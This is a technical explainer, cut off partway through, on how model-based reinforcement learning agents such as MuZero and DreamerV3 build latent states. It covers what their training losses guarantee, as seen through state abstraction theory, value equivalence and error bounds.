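# Learned dynamics models and latent states in MuZero, Dreamer and similar agents

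## How MuZero and Dreamer build and use latent states

MuZero and Dreamer are model-based reinforcement learning agents that learn by trial and error to play games and control simulated bodies. Each learns which actions lead to reward and also learns a world model, a group of neural networks that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. MuZero searches through possible futures in its world model before it acts, while Dreamer uses its world model to generate simulated experience for training a policy. Both make their predictions using latent states, which are vectors or sets of codes learned during training, with no meanings assigned to their entries by engineers.

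*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind agent. MuZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without knowing their rules, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games. Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, an agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built to control simulated robots from camera images and described in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version of Dreamer, DreamerV3, which handles more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a staged curriculum.

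High scores do not show what the latent states contain. An agent might play well because its latent states track the position and speed of every object on the screen, or because they hold a few cues that happen to be enough to pick the next action. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read an agent's plan from its world model, or to rely on that plan in a situation the agent never met in training.

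### States, observations and value in Pong

Pong is a video version of table tennis. Each player has a paddle that moves up and down, and whoever lets the ball past loses the point. At every time step the agent receives an observation (a video frame), chooses an action (paddle up, paddle down, stay) and collects a reward: 1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, 0 the rest of the time. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to that policy, with later rewards discounted:

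$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; \pi,\ s_0=s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. MuZero (on Atari) and DreamerV3 both use 0.997, so a reward 100 steps from now is worth about 0.74 times the same reward now.

The true state is the information that determines what the environment does next. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) notes that for an Atari game this is the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The player never sees this memory. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball and paddles are but not how the ball is moving. Two frames can therefore be identical even though the ball is moving left in one and right in the other, and the value and best action differ between them. A setting where the agent can't observe the full state is called a partially observable Markov decision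 process (POMDP).

An agent can recover the missing velocity by looking at several recent frames together or by keeping a memory. Hausknecht and Stone found no game among 49 standard Atari titles that stayed partially observable once the agent had the last four frames. That seems a little generous, since *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample from Ms. Pacman, where a few frames do not reveal when the ghosts will turn from edible back to dangerous. To test memory, Hausknecht and Stone made a version of Pong in which each frame is blank with probability one half. A recurrent network that received one frame at a time still learned to play it, and some of its internal units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. So a latent state can hold facts about the true state that no single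 observation contains, and it has to when the agent receives only one frame at a time.

### MuZero: three networks and a search tree

MuZero's model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad p^k,v^k=f(s^k)$$

The encoder $h$ turns past observations into a latent state. On Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, and its output is a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. It is deterministic, so it returns a single next state rather than a distribution over possible ones. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value.

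The superscript counts imagined steps. The function $h$ computes the encoded state $s^0$ from real observations, and $g$ then produces the unrolled states $s^1$, $s^2$ and so on without new observations. A subscript gives the real time step where it matters, so $s^5_t$ is the state after five applications of $g$, starting from the encoded state at time $t$.

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the encoded current state, every other node is an unrolled state, and every branch is an action. For each branch, the search stores a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$ and the prior probability $P$ that $f$ assigned to the action.

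1. Starting at the root, the search walks down the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest score under the rule below, until it comes to an action it has not tried.
2. It calls $g$ once to get the new latent state and the reward, calls $f$ once to get that state's policy and value, and adds the new node to the tree.
3. It goes back up the path. At each branch it sums the discounted predicted rewards below that point, adds the discounted value of the new node, and folds the total into $Q$.

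The score in the walk down is

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where the factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly as the node gathers visits. The first term favours actions that have looked good so far. The second is a bonus for actions with few visits, and it scales with the policy prior $P$. The scaling has a large effect. Take a node with 49 visits. An untried action with a prior of 0.1 gets a bonus of about 0.88, and one with a prior of 0.001 gets about 0.009, while MuZero rescales the $Q$ values to lie between 0 and 1. In practice the search looks hard at what the policy network already favours and may never examine the rest.

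Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. When the search ends, MuZero samples its move from the visit counts at the root, so it is most likely to choose the action the search explored most. The policy network is also trained to match these counts, and the improved network then guides later searches.

### What MuZero's loss leaves out

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play. It encodes the observations up to time $t$ and then unrolls the dynamics function for $K$ steps, typically five, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, write the loss, in slightly different notation, as

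$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{K} l^{r}(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\sum_{k=0}^{K} l^{v}(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\sum_{k=0}^{K} l^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three sums measure errors in reward, value and policy. The reward target $u$ is the reward the environment gave, and the policy target $\pi$ is the result of the search MuZero ran at that step. The value target $z$ is the final result in a board game. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards and the search's estimate of the value after them. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

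No term in MuZero's loss compares an unrolled state with a real observation. The recorded frames from $t+1$ to $t+5$ influence training only indirectly, because the searches that produced the targets started from them. The loss also has no term comparing $s^5_t$, the state MuZero predicts for time $t+5$, with $s^0_{t+5}$, the state the encoder computes when that time arrives. Both vectors represent the same moment, but they could be far apart and the loss would still be low as long as $f$ outputs the right policy and value for each. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

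MuZero's training still pushes the latent state to keep some information about the true state. In Pong, the ball's direction decides who wins the next point, so a latent state that omitted it would predict value badly. The digits on the scoreboard don't affect the next few rewards, so MuZero can drop them. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's aim as a value-equivalent model, one that gives the same value calculations as the real environment even if it gets other things wrong. Later variants add a loss for reconstructing observations or for matching unrolled states to encoded ones, neither of which the original MuZero has.

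AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor at DeepMind, searches in nearly the same way but has a perfect simulator of the game's rules. It uses the simulator to compute the position after each move in the search tree, to rule out illegal moves, and to stop at positions where the game is over. MuZero checks legality only at the root of the tree, where it can query the real environment. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network having learned to give illegal moves almost no probability. It can also search past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

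Every node in AlphaZero's tree is a position that could occur on a board, so when the search goes wrong, the cause is either poor policy or value estimates or too small a search. MuZero's search can also go wrong because its dynamics function may produce a latent state that matches no possible position, or the wrong one. Schrittwieser and colleagues still found MuZero slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go. This result is good evidence that the model serves the search well in Go, but it does little to show that the latent states represent the board, because Elo ratings measure only who wins.

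### Dreamer: memory, chance and practice in imagination

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, which Hafner and colleagues designed for PlaNet. They had compared two simpler designs. A purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A purely random one has trouble remembering anything for more than a few steps. The RSSM splits the latent state into a deterministic part $h_t$ (a vector here, not MuZero's encoder) and a stochastic part $z_t$, and in their experiments good planning needed both. In DreamerV3 the core of it reads:

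$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$$

The vector $h_t$ is the memory, which the network updates from the previous latent state and the last action. The codes $z_t$ come from the encoder $q$, which takes the current frame $x_t$ as an input. The encoder is called the posterior because it gives its distribution after the frame arrives. The prior $p$ predicts the same codes from memory alone, before the frame arrives. A latent state is called encoded if its codes come from the posterior and unrolled if they come from the prior. This layout has become common enough that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses it as the generic template for a world model.

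DreamerV3 trains the model with three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid z_t,h_t)$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big)$$

The prediction loss trains the model to predict, from the latent state, the frame $x_t$, the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues. Its first term, the reconstruction loss, is the largest difference from MuZero because it requires a decoder to redraw the screen, including the scoreboard. This loss adds up errors over the whole image, so a ball a few pixels wide contributes little to it, however important the ball is to the game.

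The other two losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In each, $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) holds one side fixed. The dynamics loss holds the posterior fixed and moves the prior towards it, so that the model gets better at predicting the encoder's output. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder's output towards what the model can predict. If this loss were too strong, it could lead the encoder to discard information that is hard to predict. The floor of 1 in both losses limits this effect, because neither loss changes the model or encoder any further once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

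Unlike MuZero's training, Dreamer's compares predicted latent states with encoded ones, but only one step ahead. Hafner and colleagues noted in 2018 that a model with perfect one-step predictions would also make perfect long-range ones, but that for a model of limited capacity, the best one-step fit need not be the best fit over many steps. They devised an extra loss for longer predictions, called latent overshooting. It helped several of the models they tried, but the final PlaNet agent did not use it.

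DreamerV3 learns its behaviour in imagination. Starting from the encoded states of recorded play, the world model runs forward for 16 steps on its own predictions. A policy network (the actor) chooses the actions, and a value network (the critic) estimates what lies beyond the horizon. Dreamer then combines predicted rewards and values into an estimate of the return at each imagined step:

$$R^{\lambda}_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t+\lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big)$$

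Dreamer's critic learns to predict the expected return under the world model, and the actor learns to increase it. If the model wrongly predicts that an action will be rewarded, the actor will learn to take that action, at least until new experience corrects the model.

When Dreamer acts in the environment, it encodes the current frame, updates its memory and samples an action from the actor, without searching. PlaNet, which had no policy network, sampled many action sequences at every step, scored them in the world model and refined the best ones. Dreamer uses unrolled states only during training, whereas MuZero generates new ones before every move.

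### Four related agents

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), an agent built for continuous control such as robot movement, has no decoder. It trains its dynamics function to match the encoding of the next observation and to predict reward and value. At each step it samples short action sequences, partly from a policy prior, scores them by predicted reward plus a value estimate at the end, and carries out only the first action of the resulting plan. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

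*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, which turns each frame into a small number of discrete tokens. A Transformer then predicts the next frame's tokens, the reward and whether the episode ends. The policy trains only on trajectories generated by this model, and it takes images decoded from the tokens as input, rather than the tokens themselves.

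Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, suspected that compressing frames into latent states loses small details that matter for play. Their agent, DIAMOND, predicts the next frame directly in pixels, using a diffusion model that starts from noise and removes it step by step, given recent frames and actions. Its world model has no compact latent state for the environment and instead carries a short stack of images from one step to the next.

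*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, LeWM, on recorded images and actions, without rewards or reconstruction. LeWM learns to predict the encoding of the next frame, while a second loss pushes the encodings toward a Gaussian distribution. Without this second loss, the encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping every frame to the same point. To act, LeWM searches for actions whose predicted end state is close to the encoding of a goal image. A follow-up, *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), trains a policy alongside the model so that it can also choose actions directly.

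### Four meanings of "correspond"

These designs train their latent states with different losses, so there is no single answer to whether those states correspond to the real environment. The question can mean whether the true state can be read from the latent state, whether unrolled states track real ones, whether the latent states are good enough for predicting value, or whether the agent's behaviour depends on them.

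A probe is a small predictor used to test whether the encoded state contains information about the true state. In Pong, one could freeze the trained agent and see whether a probe can recover the ball's position and velocity from the encoded state. Success would not show whether the policy or the search uses this information, or how much of it remains once the model predicts ahead without new frames.

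Tracking concerns that second stage. To test it in Pong, we can unroll the model for ten steps, play the same ten actions in the real game, and compare the unrolled state with the state encoded from the real game at that point. Dreamer's losses train the two states to match over one step and TD-MPC2's over a few steps, while MuZero's losses don't train them to match.

MuZero's prediction function $f$ can compute the correct value from an unrolled state even when that state is very different from the one encoded from the real observations at that step. Conversely, an imagined frame of Pong may be correct except for a missing ball, which makes it useless for predicting who wins the point. Accuracy also depends on the actions being evaluated, since a model trained mostly on its own agent's usual behavior may value that behavior correctly but misjudge a plan the agent would never try.

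Measuring the accuracy of the latent states cannot show whether behaviour depends on them, because that is a causal question. MuZero's policy network may already give the highest probability to the move that the search recommends, in which case the imagined futures did not change that move, however accurate they were. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, such as switching off the search or altering a latent state, to see whether the agent plays differently. Dreamer's encoded and unrolled states need separate tests because the actor takes an encoded state as input at every step, whereas the unrolled states shape the actor only during training.

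## What a latent state must preserve for planning

In a maze with a junction and two rooms, "left" leads from the junction to room L and "right" leads to room R. Each room is one step from an exit that gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Either action at the junction gives no immediate reward but allows a reward of 1 on the next step, so its value is 0.9. One faulty world model of this maze merges the rooms into a single latent state. Another keeps the rooms separate but swaps them, so that "left" leads to R. Both actions still have a value of 0.9 under each model, and a planner using either model will collect as much reward as a planner with a perfect model.

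No probe could recover which room the agent is in from the merged model's latent state, and the swapped model's unrolled states never match the encoded ones. Neither fault harms planning. The theory of state abstraction, much of which predates MuZero and Dreamer, describes which faults a planner can tolerate.

### Which states a planner may merge

Most of this theory assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), where the agent observes the full state. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps true states to abstract ones, and the planner treats two states as one whenever $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$. An encoder is a learned version of $\phi$.

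The strictest rule in common use is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action $a$,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid s_1,a)=P(G\mid s_2,a)\ \text{ for every group } G \text{ of bisimilar states.}$$

Bisimilar states must give the same immediate reward and lead with the same probabilities to the same groups of states, where the states in each group are also bisimilar to one another. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the Atari game Asteroids, where the asteroids' colours vary at random and don't affect play. Two screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar, as are rooms L and R.

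An MDP homomorphism can also relabel actions. In a vertically symmetric version of Pong, flipping the screen top to bottom turns "up" into "down". A homomorphism can merge each position with its mirror image if it also swaps the two actions. Bisimulation cannot merge them, because it compares the same action in both states. The planner solves the smaller problem and then translates its actions back to the original problem.

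Both rules preserve the rewards that follow from a plan, regardless of which policy chose it. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls representations with this property reward-predictive: from any starting state, any sequence of actions produces the same expected rewards in the latent model as in the environment. By contrast, a representation that only predicts values depends on the policy whose values it predicts.

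*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges the looser rules into a hierarchy of five classes. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a later paper by the same researchers, restates these results and covers both planning in the merged model and Q-learning, which estimates action values directly from experience.

| Merged states must share | Planning in the merged model | Q-learning on merged states |
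|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups (bisimulation) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can be suboptimal |

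A small grid world in the paper shows how much each class of abstraction can discard. Each state has two position coordinates, a colour and a counter, and one action changes the colour with a penalty that depends on the current colour. An abstraction must keep the colour and both coordinates to preserve all the optimal action values, but the coordinates alone are enough to preserve the best action and its value. A single coordinate is enough to determine the best action in every state, but planning with only that coordinate produces a bad policy.

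A representation can contain enough information to act perfectly but still lack information needed for planning. In the two-room example, suppose that R's exit had always paid 0.2. Leaving is the best action in either room, so the loosest rule allows them to merge. If the agent has visited both equally often, the merged exit pays 0.6 on average, and both actions at the junction are valued at 0.54. Their true values are 0.9 and 0.18. To decide which room to enter, the planner needs to know the value of each room as well as the best action inside it. The 0.54 estimate also depends on how often the agent visited each room, so a different policy for collecting data would have produced a different model.

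This affects how to interpret a probe's results. A latent state that holds enough information for the policy network to pick good moves may still hold too little for a search that compares distant positions.

### Models that give the right values

The swapped model merges nothing, so rules about merging do not explain why it works. Value equivalence does, because it compares whole models. The comparison uses the Bellman operator, which takes any function $v$ that assigns numbers to states and looks one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

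$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi,\;S'\sim p}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\big]$$

A learned model has its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and transitions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

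$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_{\pi}v=\mathcal T_{\pi}v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal V.$$

At the junction, applying the true operator for "left" to a function $v$ gives $0.9\,v(L)$, while applying the swapped model's operator gives $0.9\,v(R)$. These results are equal whenever $v$ assigns both rooms the same number, as the true value function does, so detecting the swap requires a function that assigns them different numbers.

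Larger sets $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ therefore leave fewer models that qualify. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has $99\times100\times4=39{,}600$ free transition probabilities. Grimm and colleagues proved that with $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the set of value-equivalent transition models has dimension at most $|S|(|S||A|-mk)$. With four such policies, each additional independent function lowers the limit here by 400. At 100 functions the limit is zero, and only the true transition model qualifies.

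"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues that a model with limited capacity should match the environment's Bellman updates only for a chosen set of policies $\Pi$ and functions $\mathcal V$, rather than reproduce the environment in full. Researchers usually train models by maximum likelihood, which rewards predicting every transition, relevant or not. The resulting model can be wrong about values even when another model of the same size would get them exactly right. In experiments on two small grid tasks and on balancing a pole on a cart, value-equivalent models led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, with the clearest gains on the grid tasks when the models had little capacity. This is an argument for MuZero's kind of loss over Dreamer's, at least when there is one task and $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ suit it.

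Choosing those sets is awkward, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed half of the choice. They apply the Bellman operator $k$ times rather than once and let $k$ grow. Whatever function the process starts from, it ends at the value function of $\pi$, so only the policies matter:

$$\mathcal M^{\infty}(\Pi)=\{\tilde m:\ \tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\ \text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\}$$

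A proper value equivalent (PVE) model gives every policy in $\Pi$ its true value in every state. Even when $\Pi$ contains all policies, many different models can qualify, and each is good enough for optimal planning. Because the model and the environment agree on the value of every policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Agreement on all deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state) is enough.

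Such a model can still predict moves that are impossible in the environment. Grimm and colleagues drew one at random for Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent can't move diagonally, and ran the optimal policy in the model. The resulting path was full of diagonal moves. It was useless for predicting the agent's route, but every policy still had its true value because the errors cancelled.

PVE for all policies is sufficient for optimal planning, but not always necessary. Suppose each room in the maze has a second action, waiting, and a policy goes left, exits from L at once, and would wait forever in R. This policy earns 0.9 in the real maze but nothing in the swapped model, where "left" leads to R. The swapped model therefore gives the wrong value for this policy, yet planning with it still produces an optimal policy. The merged model cannot represent such a policy. Gelada and colleagues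 would not regard this as a loss, since they call any policy that acts differently in bisimilar states "fundamentally uninteresting".

### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues also showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits its PVE error. In the simplified loss,

$$\ell^{\mu}(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(V_{t+k}-v(z_t^k)\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z_t^k)\big)^2\Big],$$

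$z_t^k$ is the latent state after $k$ unrolled steps, and $V_{t+k}$ is MuZero's Atari value target with $n$ rewards in place of ten. Let $\pi$ be the policy that produced the data and $d_\pi$ the distribution of states it visits in the long run. Then

$$\mathbb E_{d_\pi}\Big[\big(v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ C\;\mathbb E_{d_\pi}\big[\ell^{\mu}\big].$$

The left side compares the true value of a state with the value computed by running the model for $K$ steps and adding the true value function at the end. The proof has three steps:

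1. An average squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error, so a low loss means that the expected rewards and values are nearly right at each step of the unroll.
2. The terms for $k=0$ keep the value network close to the true value function, because they require it to agree with its own estimate from $n$ steps later.
3. The terms for later steps limit the error that the dynamics function adds on the way to step $K$.

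The derivation replaces MuZero's categorical losses with squared errors, leaves out the policy loss, and assumes that the tree search returns the same value as the value network. It also assumes that the largest value error in any state is less than some fixed multiple $g$ of the typical error over the states the policy visits. Grimm and colleagues call this a modest smoothness assumption, but it seems strong to me for Go, where an agent will never see most legal positions.

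The constant is also large. It equals $a(a+K+2)$, where $a=\gamma^K(g+\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma^n)$. With MuZero's Atari settings ($K=5$, $n=10$, $\gamma=0.997$) and $g$ at its minimum of 1, $C$ is about 4,800, so the typical value error could be 69 times the square root of the loss. In a game with chance events, the loss cannot reach zero, because returns vary between playthroughs and even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. The result explains what MuZero's training aims at, but it does not guarantee that a particular trained model is accurate.

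The bound's most important limit is that it covers only the policy that generated the data. Optimal planning is guaranteed only if the model gives the right values for all deterministic policies. If the model is wrong about even one, and that one is the only optimal policy, the planner can miss it. The purpose of tree search is to examine moves that the current policy would not make, and the bound does not cover those moves. Jinke He and colleagues later measured how well MuZero's model values such unfamiliar policies.

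To make the model predict values for more policies, Grimm and colleagues stored past policies with their value functions during training and added a loss for predicting those values. Across 57 Atari games, this improved the median score by a small but significant amount over an unmodified MuZero trained for the same 500 million frames.

### From small model errors to value errors

Exact rules rarely apply to a learned model. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that such rules don't help in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. A planner then needs a limit on how much harm a small mismatch can do.

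Gelada and colleagues derived one for models that predict rewards and next latent states. They define two errors, each taken at its worst over all states and actions:

$$L_R=\sup_{s,a}\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\sup_{s,a}W\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big)$$

Bars mark the latent model. $\phi P$ is the distribution of the encoded next state, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving the probability in one distribution to where it lies in the other. In a deterministic environment, $L_P$ is simply the largest distance between an unrolled state and the encoded state after one step. If $K_V$ is the most that the latent value function can change per unit of distance, then

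$$\big|Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\bar Q^{\pi}(\phi(s),a)\big|\ \le\ \frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

To see why, let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between true and latent action values. Error in the reward prediction contributes at most $L_R$ to this gap. The predicted next state may lie up to $L_P$ away from the encoded one, which contributes at most $\gamma K_V L_P$ after discounting. The gap from the real next state onwards is again at most $\Delta$, which contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$. So $\Delta\le L_R+\gamma K_V L_P+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound.

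If $L_R=0.01$, $L_P=0.02$ and $K_V=1$, the value error is at most 0.28 with a discount factor of 0.9. With 0.997, which MuZero and DreamerV3 use, the limit is about 10, or ten times the reward for a point in Pong.

The bound also needs $K_V$ to be finite. Gelada and colleagues ensure this by assuming that one step of the model always multiplies the distance between two latent states by less than $1/\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.997$ this limit is about 1.003, so small differences can barely grow at each step. They acknowledge that the assumption is fairly strong, but note that it is unnecessary if episodes end after a finite time. Keeping $K_V$ moderate can be difficult. In deterministic Pong, for example, shifting the paddle slightly can turn a hit into a miss, so two nearly identical screens can have very different values. An encoder could keep $K_V$ moderate by placing the two situations far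 apart in latent space.

A second version of the bound replaces the worst-case errors with averages over the states and actions that a policy visits. Training can measure and reduce these averages, but the guarantee then covers only the average value error under that policy. The model may still be badly wrong for states and actions the policy seldom visits.

Neither version is useful for the original MuZero, because no term in its loss reduces $L_P$. TD-MPC2's loss penalises both kinds of error. Gelada and colleagues extend their bound to total variation, a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1, and the KL divergence that Dreamer minimises limits total variation. But DreamerV3 stops minimising the divergence once it falls below 1 nat, and at 1 nat the upper limit on total variation is still 0.71, which gives little assurance about long plans.

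All of these results assume a small error and derive its consequences, but they do not show that training will make the error small. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still lists the lack of global convergence guarantees as a weakness of the field, except in tabular settings, where the agent stores a separate entry for each state.

### Latent states that predict the next latent state

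Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, connected the abstraction hierarchy to the losses of about twenty kinds of agent. They extended it to partially observable environments by encoding the history $h$ of observations and actions instead of a single state. A latent state $z=\phi(h)$ is self-predictive if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb E[r\mid h,a]=R_z(\phi(h),a),\qquad P(z'\mid h,a)=P_z(z'\mid\phi(h),a)$$

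In words, the latent state and the action are enough to predict the expected reward and the distribution of the next latent state, without the rest of the history. In an MDP, this is the same as bisimulation. If the latent-state prediction is exact for one step, it is exact for any number of steps, so a perfectly self-predictive model would not drift.

A stricter class, observation-predictive states, must also predict the next observation and must be computable from the previous latent state, the action and the new observation. Ni and colleagues proved that every observation-predictive state is self-predictive, that every self-predictive state preserves the optimal action values, and that the reverse need not hold in either case. They then classified each agent's encoder, assuming training succeeded perfectly. PlaNet and related agents are observation-predictive. TD-MPC, the predecessor of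 TD-MPC2, is self-predictive, as is EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero that adds a loss for matching latent states. They listed MuZero itself as "unknown". Its loss trains the prediction of rewards and values but not of the next latent state, and that combination fits none of the standard classes.

What MuZero's latent state preserves is unknown, but training does constrain it. The five-step reward loss trains the state to have something close to the reward-predictive property over a short horizon, though only for the kinds of action sequences the agent has played. In Go, where no reward arrives before the end of the game, nearly all of the training signal for the latent state comes from the value and policy targets.

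Adding a latent-prediction loss does more than it may seem to. Ni and colleagues proved that if an encoder yields the optimal action values and can predict its next latent state, it can also predict rewards, because the reward is the value now minus the discounted value expected at the next step:

$$R_z(z,a)=Q(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{z'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\big]$$

Latent prediction alone is not enough, however, because the encoder can map every observation to the same point, a collapse that LeWM's second loss prevents. A common remedy is a stop-gradient on the target encoding, as in Dreamer's dynamics loss. Ni and colleagues proved that this prevents collapse in a linear model under certain conditions. In simulated robot tasks with 50-dimensional latent states, agents trained without a stop-gradient earned lower returns, and their latent states lost many of their independent dimensions.

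When transitions are random, a deterministic dynamics function trained with squared error learns to predict the average of the possible next latent states. If a door leads at random to room L or room R, the average of their latent vectors may represent neither room, and the value network may never have been trained on a similar vector. Ni and colleagues show that in such environments, squared-error loss trains the model to predict only the expected next latent state, which is a weaker condition than self-prediction.

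The stricter class, which predicts observations, did not always produce the better agent. As random noise was added to the observations in robot tasks, up to 256 dimensions, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted latent states. In 20 small grid worlds with clean observations and rare rewards, predicting observations worked best. None of these experiments used pixels, so they provide little evidence of how the two approaches compare on Atari or Minecraft.

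### When an exit stops paying

If R's exit in the maze stopped giving a reward, going right would be worth 0, but the merged model would still value it at 0.9. Merging the rooms satisfied bisimulation, the strictest rule in the hierarchy, but bisimulation is defined relative to a reward function, so the merge would no longer be valid. New experience would not fix the model quickly, because the same latent state would now give a reward of 1 on some visits and 0 on others. No reward prediction could fit both until the encoder learned to separate the rooms.

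The swapped model can do worse. It has a latent state for each room, so it may soon learn that L gives a reward and R does not. The agent will then choose "right", because the model predicts that this leads to L, and will get no reward until the model's transitions change as well.

An agent with a decoder would adapt more easily if the rooms looked different, say with red walls in one and blue in the other. Its reconstruction loss would have trained it to represent the two rooms differently while the difference was still irrelevant, so only the reward prediction would need to change. However, the agent would use some of its capacity to encode wall colours that may never matter.

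Whether a mismatch between latent and true states is an error therefore depends on the rewards the agent may face and the policies its planner may consider. The merged and swapped models were faultless for the original task, but adding one task, in which only L's exit gives a reward, rules out both. Each new task narrows the set of adequate models, and under some conditions enough goals determine the true dynamics completely.

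## When rewards and goals determine the true dynamics

One extra goal is enough to rule out the swapped model of the two-room maze. The original goal gives a reward of 1 for leaving by either room's exit. The extra goal gives a reward of 1 for entering room R and nothing for leaving. An agent that has learned both goals well will value "left" and "right" at 0.9 each for the original goal, but at 0 and 1 for the extra goal. Under the swapped model, "left" leads to R and would be worth 1 for the extra goal. The agent's values are therefore inconsistent with that model, even if the agent never learned a model of its own.

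### From action values back to dynamics

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) turned this reasoning into an algorithm called P-learning. Q-learning adjusts an agent's action values until they satisfy the Bellman equation for the environment. P-learning instead holds the action values, policy and reward functions fixed, and adjusts candidate transition probabilities until they satisfy the same equation.

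For each goal $g$ and next state $s'$, let

$$M(g,s')=r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g)$$

be the worth of arriving in $s'$: the reward on arrival plus the discounted value from there on, which comes from the agent's own action values. The value of an action is the average of $M$ over the states it may lead to. In a finite environment this gives a linear system for each state and action:

$$M\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)=Q(s,a)$$

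The matrix $M$ has a row for each goal and a column for each state. $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ lists the unknown probabilities of the next states, and $Q(s,a)$ lists the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ for each goal.

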